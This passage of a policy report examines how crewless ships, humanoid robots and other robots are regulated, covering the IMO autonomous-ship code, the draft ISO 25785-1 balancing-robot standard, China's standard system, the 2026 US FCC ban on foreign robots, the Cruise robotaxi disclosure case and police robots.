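Suppose an owner registers a crewless freighter in a country with a lenient registry, runs it from a control centre in a second country and sends it to Rotterdam.

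The flag state has a lot of discretion. The code applies only where it considers other rules impracticable or insufficient. The flag state can also agree to waive chapters of the goal-based part, depending on how the ship will operate, and accept a different approval process. Delegations at the May session said that many developing countries still lack the technical expertise to oversee such vessels, so even an honest flag state could approve a bad ship.

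In Rotterdam, a Dutch inspector boards the ship. Faulty fire doors are among the problems that Paris MoU inspectors record most often, and the inspector can test a door by closing it. Collision-avoidance software is much harder to test while the ship is tied to a quay. The code provides for detailed data logs, kept for at least 30 days, which the flag state and accident investigators can request, but it does not list port inspectors among the authorities who can do so. The operations centre is abroad, so the inspector can examine its certificate but has no authority to search the building.

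The inspector also needs a legal reason to detain the ship. The Tokyo MOU lists the treaties on which its members base their inspections. The list includes SOLAS and the international collision regulations, so an officer in a member's port could act if the freighter broke either, but it does not include the MASS Code. Dutch officers likewise enforce binding treaties, and failing to meet a voluntary code does not in itself breach a treaty.

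A country can still set conditions for entering its ports, which gives a strict country considerable power. IMO's resolution adopting the code urges governments to facilitate the operation of autonomous ships only if they are satisfied that the ships comply with the code. The resolution also allows additional safety measures within each country's jurisdiction. The Netherlands could therefore ask for the test reports before letting the freighter in. An owner whose business depends on Rotterdam would probably provide them, but one who trades only between lenient ports would not need to.

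Because software faults are so hard to find in port, a detention would have to be very costly to deter an owner from skipping software tests. If skipping them saves $1 million a year, and inspectors board once a year and would find the problem one time in fifty, the detention would have to cost the owner more than $50 million, which may be more than the ship is worth.

The published rankings would hardly help, because they combine all of a flag's ships. Liberia could have had about 130 more detentions over the three years and stayed on the White List. If a registry of that size approved twenty unsafe crewless ships and inspectors detained each one three times, it would still be on the White List. The Tokyo MOU began publishing lists of good and bad shipping companies in 2026, which might expose a careless operator sooner.

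A binding code would give inspectors firmer grounds for detaining a ship. But they would still have to argue that the ship fails to meet a goal such as safe navigation when its flag state has certified that it does.

### Naval robots

The code excludes warships, naval auxiliaries and other ships that a government owns or operates and uses only for non-commercial service. SOLAS also exempts warships. The law of the sea gives them immunity, so foreign port officers cannot board them without consent. A navy can therefore send a crewless vessel through the same strait as a crewless freighter even if the navy's vessel has no certificate under the code, no designated master and no planned fallback state.

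Whether a crewless boat counts as a warship is debatable, because the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as having a crew under military discipline. This makes little difference here, because a navy's crewless boat would still be exempt as a government ship in non-commercial service. It could lose that exemption if the government also used it to carry commercial cargo.

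Naval robots must follow the international collision regulations, which apply to all vessels on the high seas, including warships. But only the navy's own government can check beforehand that their software obeys the regulations. Other states can do little more than protest or claim compensation after a collision.

At the session that adopted the code, the committee also passed a resolution on attacks on merchant ships in and around the Strait of Hormuz. It reported that 38 ships had been attacked and at least 11 seafarers killed, and listed drone boats among the threats to shipping. The committee blamed Iran and demanded that the attacks stop. Fifty-nine states voted in favour and 33 abstained. Russia and Iran, which accused the United States and Israel of aggression, voted against. The committee urged its members to raise the drone boats with the UN Security Council and other UN agencies.

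## Humanoid robots: separate national standards and a United States import ban

Shutting down a humanoid robot can be dangerous because it may fall on someone. No international standard yet sets safety requirements for factory and warehouse robots that must balance to stay upright. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, is drafting one, while China is writing a large set of its own. In July 2026 the United States barred new models of foreign-made humanoids from its market because of concerns about hacking, spying and dependence on foreign suppliers rather than the risk of falls.

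### Why cutting the power is not enough

An ordinary industrial robot is an arm bolted to the floor. When a worker presses the emergency stop, the motors lose power, brakes clamp the joints and the arm stays roughly where it was. Engineers call this a category 0 stop. In a category 1 stop, the machine comes to a controlled halt before losing power. Both stops end with the power off, which designers treat as the safe condition.

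A two-legged robot stays upright by correcting its balance many times a second. Without power it can't make those corrections, and locking its joints only turns it into a statue that may topple. A rough calculation shows the danger. If a stiff robot of height *L* tips over like a uniform rod pivoting at its feet, its head hits the floor at a speed of

√(3*gL*),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a robot 1.7 metres tall, that is about 7 metres per second, or 25 kilometres per hour. Starting from a lean of 5 degrees, the fall takes about 1.2 seconds. A real robot might buckle at the knees and land more gently, but anyone within reach would still have very little time to move.

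The robot could kneel or sit before the power goes off. Its battery, motors, sensors and software would have to keep working for perhaps a few seconds, but a fault in one of them may have caused the emergency. A backup battery and a second controller would help, but they would add weight and cost.

Sometimes the robot doesn't have time to kneel. If its hand is crushing a worker's arm, the hand must let go at once, but the legs still need power to keep the robot from falling on the worker. The designer could cut power to the arms alone, but a sudden change in the arms can also upset the robot's balance.

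### What the draft standard covers

The draft, ISO 25785-1, applies to industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability". ISO defines these as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They may have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels, and any number of arms.

Existing standards leave a gap here, according to the proposal for the new standard on the website of BSI, the British standards body. The table shows how the main standards apply to a humanoid.

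| Standard | Main subject | Gap for humanoids |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and their installation | Risks from moving around |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Robots that must balance |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots | Industrial workplaces |
| ISO 25785-1 (draft) | Balancing robots in industrial workplaces | Homes, shops and other places open to the public |

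The draft standard would still leave out many humanoids. Suppose a company uses the same model in three jobs. The draft covers a robot that carries boxes by itself in a warehouse closed to the public, but not one that greets customers in a shop. It also excludes a robot in the same warehouse if a remote operator alone controls its speed and direction, even though that robot could fall just as hard as the one working by itself.

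The draft also excludes some industrial hazards, including extreme climates, explosive surroundings and loads such as molten metal. A planned second part will cover how companies integrate these robots into particular jobs. That is a separate problem because a robot that balances well with empty hands may be unsteady while lifting a heavy box onto a high shelf.

ISO is revising its 2014 standard for service robots in homes and shops. The revision, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), completed its enquiry stage in November 2024. A standards catalogue gives the revision's publication date as March 2026 but still lists it as unpublished. ISO 25874, which sets out safety requirements common to service and industrial robots, is only a working draft.

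Work on ISO 25785-1 began in July 2025, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*. Novanta is a supplier with a seat in the working group, where manufacturers and safety engineers debate the wording line by line. By June 2026 the draft had reached consultation in the full committee. It must then go to a wider vote of national standards bodies before publication.

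No single country can block a draft international standard in ISO's robotics committee. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. ISO lists 33 participating members for the committee, so if all of them voted, at least 22 would have to vote in favour. The committee's remit excludes military robots, so this process does not cover an army's humanoids, just as the shipping code does not cover a navy's crewless boats.

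### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

ISO cannot fine a manufacturer or take a robot off the market. Its standards become enforceable when a buyer writes them into a contract or a government links them to a law. The European Union links standards to law through its Machinery Regulation (Regulation 2023/1230), which is due to replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027.

The regulation sets essential safety requirements and leaves the technical detail to standards. For example, a machine must be stable enough not to overturn or fall, and an interruption of its power supply must not create a dangerous situation. Both requirements are difficult for a humanoid to meet. The regulation itself doesn't specify how long a robot must stay upright after its main battery fails.

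A European standard can fill in such details. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies for one, they adopt it, and the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, authorities must presume that a machine built to the standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity").

Suppose two companies each bring out a humanoid robot for warehouses. The first follows a listed standard, so an inspector who thinks its robot is unstable has to find evidence of that. The second has invented another way for its robot to stop safely. It can also sell its robot, but it must show through its own risk assessment and tests that the design meets the law. The standard is therefore voluntary, although most companies have a good reason to follow it.

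The presumption covers only what the standard covers. A humanoid that passed every balance test could still violate the regulation if its safety software were easy to tamper with.

Most manufacturers can declare conformity themselves, whereas a carmaker needs type approval. But an outside body must assess some machines, including those whose safety functions depend on self-evolving machine-learning software. It is debatable whether this includes a humanoid that learned to balance in simulation and whose software no longer changes.

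ISO 25785-1 is at an early stage of gaining this legal role. The German standards body DIN records it as a planned European standard, with work starting in January 2026. The draft was still in committee in June, so it is very unlikely to be finished, adopted and listed by 20 January. Manufacturers will at first have to prove the safety of their balancing robots without it, and European authorities may disagree about what counts as proof.

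### China's hundred standards

In February 2026 China issued a national standard system for humanoid robots and embodied intelligence, meaning AI that controls a physical body. A standard system is a plan of which standards to write and how they fit together. Its six parts cover common terms, computing, limbs and components, complete robots, applications, and safety and ethics. A draft plan in August set a target of at least 100 standards by 2028, and China approved several national standards for humanoids in the autumn.

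Chinese national standards are either mandatory (coded GB) or recommended (coded GB/T). The law forbids anyone to make, sell or import a product that fails a mandatory standard. Recommended standards are voluntary, but a company must meet one if it publicly claims to follow it, or if a contract or regulation requires it.

The target of 100 standards is therefore a poor guide to how strictly China will control humanoids. If all 100 were recommended standards, a manufacturer could ignore them all and still sell its robots, as long as it met the general law on product safety. Even a single mandatory standard, such as one on falls, would give the government some control, because manufacturers would have to meet it. China has chosen mandatory standards for driverless cars.

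ISO's draft covers the hazards that self-balancing robots pose on industrial sites. China's system is much broader, and many of its standards will probably concern compatibility more than safety. A common connector for robot hands, for instance, lets a factory change suppliers but doesn't protect a nearby worker. The nearest counterpart to the ISO draft would be a Chinese safety standard for complete robots, with requirements for what must happen when the power fails.

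If one standard required a robot to kneel before its motors lost power and the other required an immediate cut, manufacturers would need two designs, which could be expensive. China has avoided such conflicts before by adopting ISO texts. Its recommended standard for personal assistance robots, GB/T 36530 of 2018, is based on ISO 13482. China could do the same with ISO 25785-1, though it may not want to wait for ISO to finish it.

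### The American ban

The United States could block robots using its existing radio rules. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must authorise most electronic devices before anyone may import, market or sell them in the country. Ordinarily it checks whether a device causes radio interference. A connected robot needs this authorisation, so the FCC can keep it off the market by refusing to grant it.

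The FCC refuses to authorize anything on its Covered List, which it maintains under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019. At first the list named particular companies, such as Huawei. In December 2025 the government began adding whole categories of foreign products, starting with drones.

On 27 July 2026 a group of government agencies convened by the White House sent the FCC a determination that foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" pose an unacceptable risk to national security. The FCC concluded that the law required it to add these devices to the list, and did so in a notice published the next day (FCC, 2026). It can't add equipment on its own initiative, according to the accompanying fact sheet (FCC, 2026).

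The ban covers far more than humanoids. A covered robot moves along the ground, operates at a distance from a person and weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station. It also has a sensor, control software and a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) notes that robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers count if they meet this definition. The exclusions include road vehicles, drones, underwater robots, medical devices and fixed industrial robots. Fixed welding arms are therefore outside the ban, even though they could kill a worker.

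The ban applies only to new models, according to the fact sheet. People can keep using robots they already own, and shops can keep importing and selling models that the FCC has already authorised. The ban doesn't affect purchases by federal agencies. Members of Congress have proposed further restrictions in two bills, the American Security Robotics Act and the GUARD Act. The first would stop federal agencies from buying or operating ground robots made by companies from China and other rival countries.

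### What makes a robot foreign

A robot is exempt from the ban if it qualifies as a "domestic end product" under government purchasing rules. It must be manufactured in the United States, and American components must account for more than 65 percent of its total component cost. K&L Gates says the threshold will be 70 percent from 2029, but Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) cites the purchasing regulation itself, which sets it at 75 percent.

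For example, a humanoid assembled in Ohio from components costing $20,000, including $14,000 of American ones, has an American share of 70 percent. Its maker can sell it now, provided that it gets the usual radio authorisation. In 2029 the same mix of components would make the robot foreign. Replacing $1,000 of foreign motors with American ones at the same price would raise the share to exactly 75 percent, but the robot would still fail because the share has to exceed 75 percent.

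Parts from allies count as foreign, so Japanese motors are treated the same as Chinese ones. The company's nationality and the country where the robot was designed don't matter. A Chinese company could in principle design a humanoid in Hangzhou and avoid the ban by building it in Ohio from mostly American parts, but an American company that built its own design in Mexico could not avoid it.

Sidley points out that the Commerce Department aimed its connected-car rule at vehicles and parts with links to China or Russia and phased it in by model year. The robot ban, by contrast, applies to products from every foreign country and took effect at once.

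### Exemptions since September

A manufacturer has until 1 January 2028 to ask the Department of War for a Conditional Approval, which takes a particular robot or class of robots off the list. The department considers security, the supply chain and the company's commitment to manufacturing in the United States, according to Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026).

Sidley reports that applicants must state in their manufacturing commitment how many people they will hire, how many square feet of factory space they will add and how much they will invest. A company officer certifies the application, and quarterly reports compare progress with the plan. If the company breaks its commitments, the department can end the approval and bar it from applying again.

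By 23 October 2026, seven companies had obtained approvals for robots. Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) names Husqvarna, ANSCER Robotics, the South Korean company T-Robotics and four American companies. Their products include a floor cleaner and automated warehouse vehicles. None of the seven is based in China. *FCC Adds Exemptions To Drone, Router, Robotics Bans* (Dreid, 2026) reported that the FCC had added more exemptions by 18 November.

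Researchers can still import foreign robots that are not for sale, but in July the FCC proposed cutting the allowance from 4,000 units to 40. That might be enough for a laboratory studying how humanoids fall, but could be too few for a company testing a fleet.

Tariffs may come next. On 28 October President Trump accepted a Commerce Department finding that imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security. He ordered trade negotiations, with a report on them due by about 26 April 2027. According to Mintz, the order has not yet imposed any tariffs or quotas. Any that follow could also apply to the fixed industrial robots that the FCC did not restrict.

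### The security case for the ban

A humanoid in a house or factory carries cameras and microphones and can move things. The determination quoted by the FCC warns that foreign robots could help intelligence services watch Americans, and that attackers could "remotely commandeer the robots". Three incidents support the claim that such robots are insecure.

In April 2025 a report described a backdoor in a four-legged robot from the Chinese company Unitree. This hidden means of access let outsiders use the camera and fully control the robot. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) quotes John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on China, calling the backdoor intentional. Unitree replied that its newer models, including its humanoids, had a more secure version and were unaffected.

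Five months later, security researchers disclosed a different flaw that did affect Unitree humanoids. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, an attacker could wirelessly take over a robot, which could then infect others nearby. Unitree may have been right that its newer models lacked the earlier backdoor, but this flaw still made them insecure.

In early 2026, another flaw exposed household robots around the world, including their live cameras, microphones and maps of people's homes. K&L Gates cites reports that it affected as many as 7,000 robots.

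These incidents prove poor security, but they don't show that a foreign government took control of a robot. A careless American manufacturer could make the same mistakes. Supporters of a ban can answer that a government has power over the companies within its borders and might order one to send out a harmful software update after a robot had passed inspection. This argument is stronger than the one based on hacking, but it better supports a rule about who controls the software than a rule about where the motors come from.

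The concern about supply is easier to document. Chinese-made humanoids accounted for nearly 90 percent of worldwide sales in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Omdia cited in Digital Trends' *The US is trying to kick foreign robots out*. If American factories came to rely on them, China could cut off new robots or spare parts during a dispute. Policy Gradients' *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots* argues that the United States acted before foreign robots became as embedded as foreign telephone equipment once did. It also welcomes the ban as industrial policy that gives American manufacturers a protected market.

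### Objections from manufacturers

Chinese manufacturers can object that the rule includes no technical test they could pass. Even if Unitree fixed every known flaw, a new model built in China would remain on the list unless the Department of War approved it. An American-made robot with the required share of American parts stays off the list without a security review under this measure.

A government could instead require every manufacturer, wherever its factory is, to follow existing good practice for computer-controlled machines. Vermeer and colleagues at RAND judge that this practice, if companies applied it properly, could reduce most of the risks from robots. They also worry that highly capable AI in very mobile robots could create a more serious vulnerability, so their work doesn't rule out tighter controls on humanoids.

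American companies disagree about the ban. Agility Robotics and Nori Robotics welcome protection from cheaper Chinese competitors. Other founders told reporters that the 65 percent threshold is nearly impossible to reach because American motors, sensors and actuators are too expensive, slow to arrive or unavailable. Employees have reportedly carried parts from China in their luggage to keep prototypes going. Michael Perry of Persona AI, a humanoid company, asked for incentives as well as restrictions.

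The ban could therefore delay the American suppliers it is meant to help. If start-ups cannot get motors, they cannot build robots, and an American motor factory would lack those customers. Conditional Approvals ease this problem for companies that can promise to invest, but a small company may not be able to promise much investment.

### Does the ban weaken a common safety standard?

In an invented example, a Chinese company would have to spend $30 million to make its humanoid meet ISO 25785-1. Selling to customers who insist on the standard would add $20 million in profit in Europe and $15 million in the United States. With both markets open, the company would gain $5 million by redesigning the robot. With the American market closed, it would lose $10 million and have no commercial reason to comply. If the added profit in Europe alone were $35 million, the company would still gain from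 the redesign despite the ban. The ban's effect on compliance therefore depends on how much profit compliance would bring in the remaining markets.

The ban also reduces the pressure on American manufacturers, because a warehouse owner who dislikes how an American humanoid stops can no longer threaten to buy a new Chinese model. But the owner can still refuse to buy any humanoid, and an American company that wants to sell in Europe still has to meet European law.

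Nobody has measured either effect on humanoids. The ban is four months old and the ISO standard is unfinished, so there are no before-and-after compliance rates to compare. Drones offer only a partial comparison. Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban* reports that Chinese civilian drone exports to the United States fell by 60 to 70 percent from a year earlier after the manufacturer DJI went on the list. The drop shows how quickly a listing can reduce sales, but not whether DJI then spent less on safety.

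China's separate standards are weak evidence too. China issued its standard system five months before the ban, so the ban didn't cause it. Losing American customers might make Chinese companies less interested in an international text, but they would still have Europe and other export markets to consider.

To return to the American market under an exemption, a manufacturer has to satisfy the Department of War on security and promise factories and jobs. Meeting ISO 25785-1 would not by itself get its robot off the list. The government could have made compliance with a common standard a condition of exemption, which would have given foreign manufacturers a strong reason to comply.

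The ban may also make it harder to improve robots already on sale. Under the FCC's rules, a listed model must stay as it was when the commission authorised it. Without an exception, even a security patch would have been illegal. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) therefore allows, until at least 1 January 2029, software updates that protect consumers.

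That waiver does not cover hardware changes. Suppose ISO publishes its standard in 2028 and a Chinese manufacturer finds that its humanoid needs a backup battery to kneel safely after a power failure. The manufacturer could sell the old version in the United States but would need special permission to sell the safer one. Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) reports that the FCC gave its first such permission for robots to Intel in October 2026. It lasts for one year and covers changes to automated vehicles already working in Intel's factories.

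## Many regulators in one country: the United States

The United States has no general regulator for robots. Federal agencies took charge of the robots that appeared in fields they already regulated, such as aviation and medicine, while states and cities kept powers of their own. The FCC can keep a new foreign-made humanoid out of the country, but other agencies decide whether an American-made one is safe to work beside. Which agency decides depends on where the robot works and what it does.

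### Which agency covers which robot

| Robot | Main authority | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| Drones | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Sets flight rules and certifies aircraft designs |
| Cars | NHTSA for vehicle design, states for use on public roads | NHTSA can fine companies and order recalls; many states issue and suspend permits |
| Workplace machines | Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), or a state programme in its place | Inspects workplaces and fines employers |
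| Medical robots | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Reviews surgical robots before sale |
| Consumer products | Consumer Product Safety Commission for injuries, Federal Trade Commission for privacy and false advertising | Act mostly after sale, through recalls and lawsuits |
| Police robots | City councils, state legislatures and courts | Allow, restrict or forbid particular uses |
| Military robots | Department of War | Reviews its own weapons under its own directive |

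Suppose a company makes a robot that lifts patients. If the company sells it to hospitals as a medical device, the FDA regulates it. If the robot injures a nurse, OSHA can investigate and fine the hospital as her employer, but it cannot make the manufacturer recall the same model from other hospitals. A home version sold without medical claims would fall under the Consumer Product Safety Commission, even if its motors and software were identical.

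Authority over road vehicles is divided further. NHTSA regulates the design of trucks, while the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) regulates how companies operate them. The two agencies answer to different committees of the House of Representatives, as Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026) explains. A single bill on driverless trucks can therefore involve both committees.

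Agencies also face similar technical questions separately. A bill described in AVweb's *House Panel Advances AAM Certification Bill* would direct the FAA to plan for uncrewed aircraft to have safety "comparable" to that of crewed aircraft on similar missions, but the bill doesn't define the term. NHTSA has a similar difficulty with the benchmark of a competent and careful human driver.

### Calo's proposal for a robotics commission

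Around 2010 Toyota owners reported that their cars had accelerated by themselves. NHTSA found that floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal, but it lacked the expertise to rule out a software fault, so it asked NASA to look for one. In February 2011 NASA's engineers reported finding no electronic cause.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, opened his 2014 argument for a new federal agency with this story. He wrote that NASA could examine an occasional Toyota, but that the government could not rely on that as robots became common. His white paper for the Brookings think tank, *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*, argues that different robots raise related problems. They can physically hurt people, they can behave in useful ways that their operators did not predict, and people respond to them as if they were alive. Calo argued that agencies handling each kind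 of robot separately would learn slowly and repeat one another's mistakes.

He gave several examples. Nevada's first law on driverless cars defined "autonomous" so broadly that it covered ordinary cars with automatic braking, and the state had to replace the definition. The FAA treated drones as an air safety issue and considered privacy only under outside pressure. Some critics thought the FDA had approved robotic surgery too quickly by treating it like ordinary keyhole surgery.

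Calo's Federal Robotics Commission would start with a handful of engineers and experts in law and policy. They would advise the other agencies, lawmakers and courts, and direct money to basic research. The commission would not make rules or punish anyone, at least at first, because Calo thought general enforcement would be harmful so early in the industry's development.

Some critics thought the commission would duplicate existing work. In Robohub's *When it comes to regulating robotics, multiple questions are at issue* (2014), Frank Tobe, who published a robotics news site, complained that Calo had ignored the National Robotics Initiative, the robotics groups in Congress and the White House's coordination work. Calo conceded that bodies such as the White House science office could hold some of the expertise, but replied that spreading it across several offices would make less sense as robots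 became more important.

*Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, predicted that the commissioners would seek bigger budgets and more power, and compared the likely result to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's effect on nuclear power. Calo's proposal gives this worry some support, since he wanted the "kernel of an agency" that could eventually regulate. He also acknowledged the risk of capture, where an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees, but considered that a problem with agencies in general.

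Robots may also be too varied for one agency to oversee. Tobe pointed out that experts had not agreed on what a robot was, and Calo's examples included stock-trading software and radios that choose their own frequencies. An engineer who understands surgical arms may know little about trading software or radios. This is a stronger objection to a single regulator than to an advisory office, which could hire different specialists and leave the decisions to the FDA or the FAA.

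Congress has not created the commission. The closest proposal in 2026 is for a temporary commission with a different purpose. Jay Obernolte and two colleagues introduced the *National Commission on Robotics Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in February, and senators introduced a companion bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) in June. Each bill would set up an 18-member commission that would report within two years and close 18 months later. The listed subjects include competitiveness, supply chains and recruiting talent but not safety, although the members could add other matters.

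The House bill shows how hard robots are to define. One of its five definitions covers machines that sense their surroundings, process the information and act on those surroundings, which could include an automatic door. The bill went to four House committees because it covered subjects under each one's jurisdiction. Obernolte also proposed a separate commission on military robotics in an amendment filed in June with the House Rules Committee (2026).

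### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The robotaxi braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software did not detect that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day, according to findings by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise published. The company planned to disclose the dragging by playing a video. The firm found that in three meetings, internet problems probably kept officials from seeing the whole video, and Cruise's staff did not describe the missing part. The table shows what each public body learned and did.

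| Body | What it learned from Cruise | What it could do | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco police, fire and transport officials | Saw the full video on 3 October and asked about the dragging | Investigate the crash, but not suspend robotaxis | Rescued the pedestrian and investigated |
| NHTSA | Saw a faulty showing on 3 October, then received the full video that afternoon | Investigate, fine and seek a recall | Opened an investigation on 16 October 2023 and imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024 |
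| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Saw a faulty showing on 3 October and received the full video on 13 October | Suspend permits for driverless cars | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Spoke to Cruise on 3 October and received the full video on 19 October | Suspend passenger permits and fine | Suspended the passenger permit, began penalty proceedings on 1 December 2023 and later settled for $112,500 |
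| US Justice Department | Investigated later | Prosecute | Obtained a $500,000 criminal fine in November 2024 |

NHTSA therefore had the full video ten days before the DMV did, but it issues no robotaxi permits that it could suspend. It could press for a recall, which usually takes longer than suspending a permit. The DMV could immediately take Cruise's driverless cars off California's roads, and did so 11 days after receiving the video. City officials discussed the dragging with Cruise on the first day but had no authority over its permits.

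A single regulator with all these powers might have acted sooner, but it might also have seen only one broken video and learned nothing more. The DMV said it first heard of the dragging from another government agency, so having several regulators made the omission harder to hide.

Cruise's written reports were incomplete too. NHTSA's *Consent Order* describes a standing rule that requires companies to report certain crashes within one day and update the report on the tenth day. Cruise's reports of 3 and 11 October left out the dragging, which first appeared in its report of 3 November. In the settlement, Cruise also agreed to report every 90 days for two years on its mileage, software changes, traffic violations and safety measures.

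Federal prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record to influence an investigation. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California describes the resulting agreement in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years if Cruise paid the fine, cooperated and ran a safety compliance programme. The office also accepted that technical problems had interrupted the video shown to NHTSA.

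The California commission's proceedings also concerned disclosure. Fortune (2024) reported in January that Cruise might face a $1.5 million fine over the alleged cover-up and had offered $75,000. The final settlement was $112,500, according to Humanoid Liability, a website about robot injuries. The three financial penalties therefore came to about $2.1 million, all for what Cruise told regulators rather than for the dragging.

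Losing the permits probably hurt Cruise more. California's order applied only within the state, but Cruise halted driverless operations nationwide, and a month after the crash it recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update, as Newsday reported. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. It cited cost and competition, so the crash was at most part of the reason.

How much GM knew in October 2023 is unclear. Quinn Emanuel represented both GM and Cruise, and the legal scholar Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits GM's.

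### Bills that would override state rules

Congress can make federal law override state law, which lawyers call preemption. When a federal safety standard covers some aspect of a vehicle, a state cannot impose a different standard on the same aspect. No federal standard yet covers automated driving, so states set their own rules, which range from requiring permits to banning vehicles without a driver.

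The SELF DRIVE Act would change this for cars and trucks. A manufacturer would have to prepare a safety case, and states could no longer block the sale of a vehicle that had one. States would keep their authority over traffic, registration and insurance, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. A House panel advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February 2026. Debbie Dingell, the leading Democratic sponsor, withdrew her support and voted against it, though she still expected the parties to agree eventually (Smart Cities Dive, 2026).

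The Cruise suspension could fall on either side of that line. California could argue that it was controlling traffic, while the company could argue that the state was keeping an approved product off the market. A court would probably have to decide.

An early draft of the bill also included a national crash database that would replace NHTSA's standing reporting rule. According to FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* (2026), state agencies would be able to read the database but not require companies to report the same crashes to them separately. With such a database, the DMV could have read Cruise's crash report sooner, but that report omitted the dragging.

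The BUILD America 250 Act, a highway funding bill, would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a safety standard for driverless trucks. It would require a person on board driverless trucks carrying certain hazardous materials and driverless vehicles that mainly carry children. According to Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* (2026), the bill could override at least some state and local rules. A House committee approved the bill 62 to 2 in May, but the full House never voted on it.

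The current highway law expires on 11 December 2026 and will probably be extended again rather than replaced, according to Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January and may start again with a different bill, but *Thursday's Headlines Take On the Status Quo* (Aued, 2026) reported in November that Rick Larsen, who is due to lead the House transportation committee, still supports the existing bill.

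San Francisco's leaders want federal help to keep driverless cars from obstructing emergency crews, a problem the city cannot fix alone. ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) reports that they backed a July proposal to set national standards for this.

A separate draft on artificial intelligence would override for three years state laws on how developers build AI models, but not state rules on the use of AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the bills from the draft had reached the House floor by mid-September. If the override became law, it might block a state's rules on how developers build the model that controls a humanoid, but not its rules on where the humanoid may work.

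### Armed police robots

Cities and states have more say over police robots. In July 2016 a gunman in Dallas killed five police officers and then held out in a college building. After negotiations failed, police put about a pound (half a kilogram) of explosive on a bomb-disposal robot, steered it close to him and set off the charge, killing him. This was apparently the first time American police had used a robot to kill someone. The police chief approved the plan during the standoff, and a grand jury later declined to charge any officers.

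San Francisco's elected officials debated in advance whether police could use robots to kill. A 2021 California law requires local governing bodies to approve police policies on military equipment, including some robots. On 29 November 2022 the city's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 to let police use robots for deadly force as a last resort, when lives were in imminent danger. The police said they had no plans to fit robots with guns but might use explosives. After protests, the board voted on 6 December to bar deadly use for the time being and sent the question back to a committee.

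Both cities were considering robots under remote control, so a person would decide whether to kill. Choosing a rule beforehand still matters, because a chief has little time to consult anyone during a siege. The Policing Project, a group at New York University's law school, recommends that lawmakers specify what police robots may do and that outside officials audit their use. It also recommends requiring manufacturers to be able to disable a robot after selling it if police use it unlawfully, though hackers could try to exploit the same capability.

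Because local governments can set their own rules, police in another city could be allowed to kill with a robot that San Francisco police may not use that way. Congress could narrow such differences by attaching conditions to federal police grants. Courts already apply the Constitution's limits on deadly force to every police department, whether officers use a gun or an explosive robot.

### Who can settle a conflict

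A dispute over warning devices for broken-down trucks went through an agency, a court and Congress. Federal rules require the devices to be placed on the road around a stopped truck, so in effect someone has to be on board to place them. In 2023 Aurora and Waymo, two companies developing driverless trucks, asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) to let them use flashing beacons on the cab instead. The agency refused, and the companies sued.

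A settlement in October 2025 gave Aurora a limited waiver that must be renewed every three months. Reason's *House Transportation Bill Eliminates Obscure Rule That Effectively Bans Driverless Trucks* (2026) explains that the BUILD America 250 Act would permit the beacons nationwide and stop FMCSA from banning them again. The agency would have to comply even if it still thought its old rule was safer.

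Congress can leave such conflicts unresolved for years. Versions of the SELF DRIVE Act failed in 2017 and 2021. But Congress can also impose a rule on federal agencies and, within constitutional limits, on the states, and courts can enforce that rule against a state that objects.

If the United States and China disagreed over a robot, no legislature would have authority over both. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute between states only if they have accepted its jurisdiction. The UN Security Council can issue binding orders on matters of peace and security, but the United States and China can each veto them.

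## Armed drone exports: limits agreed by some makers and not by others

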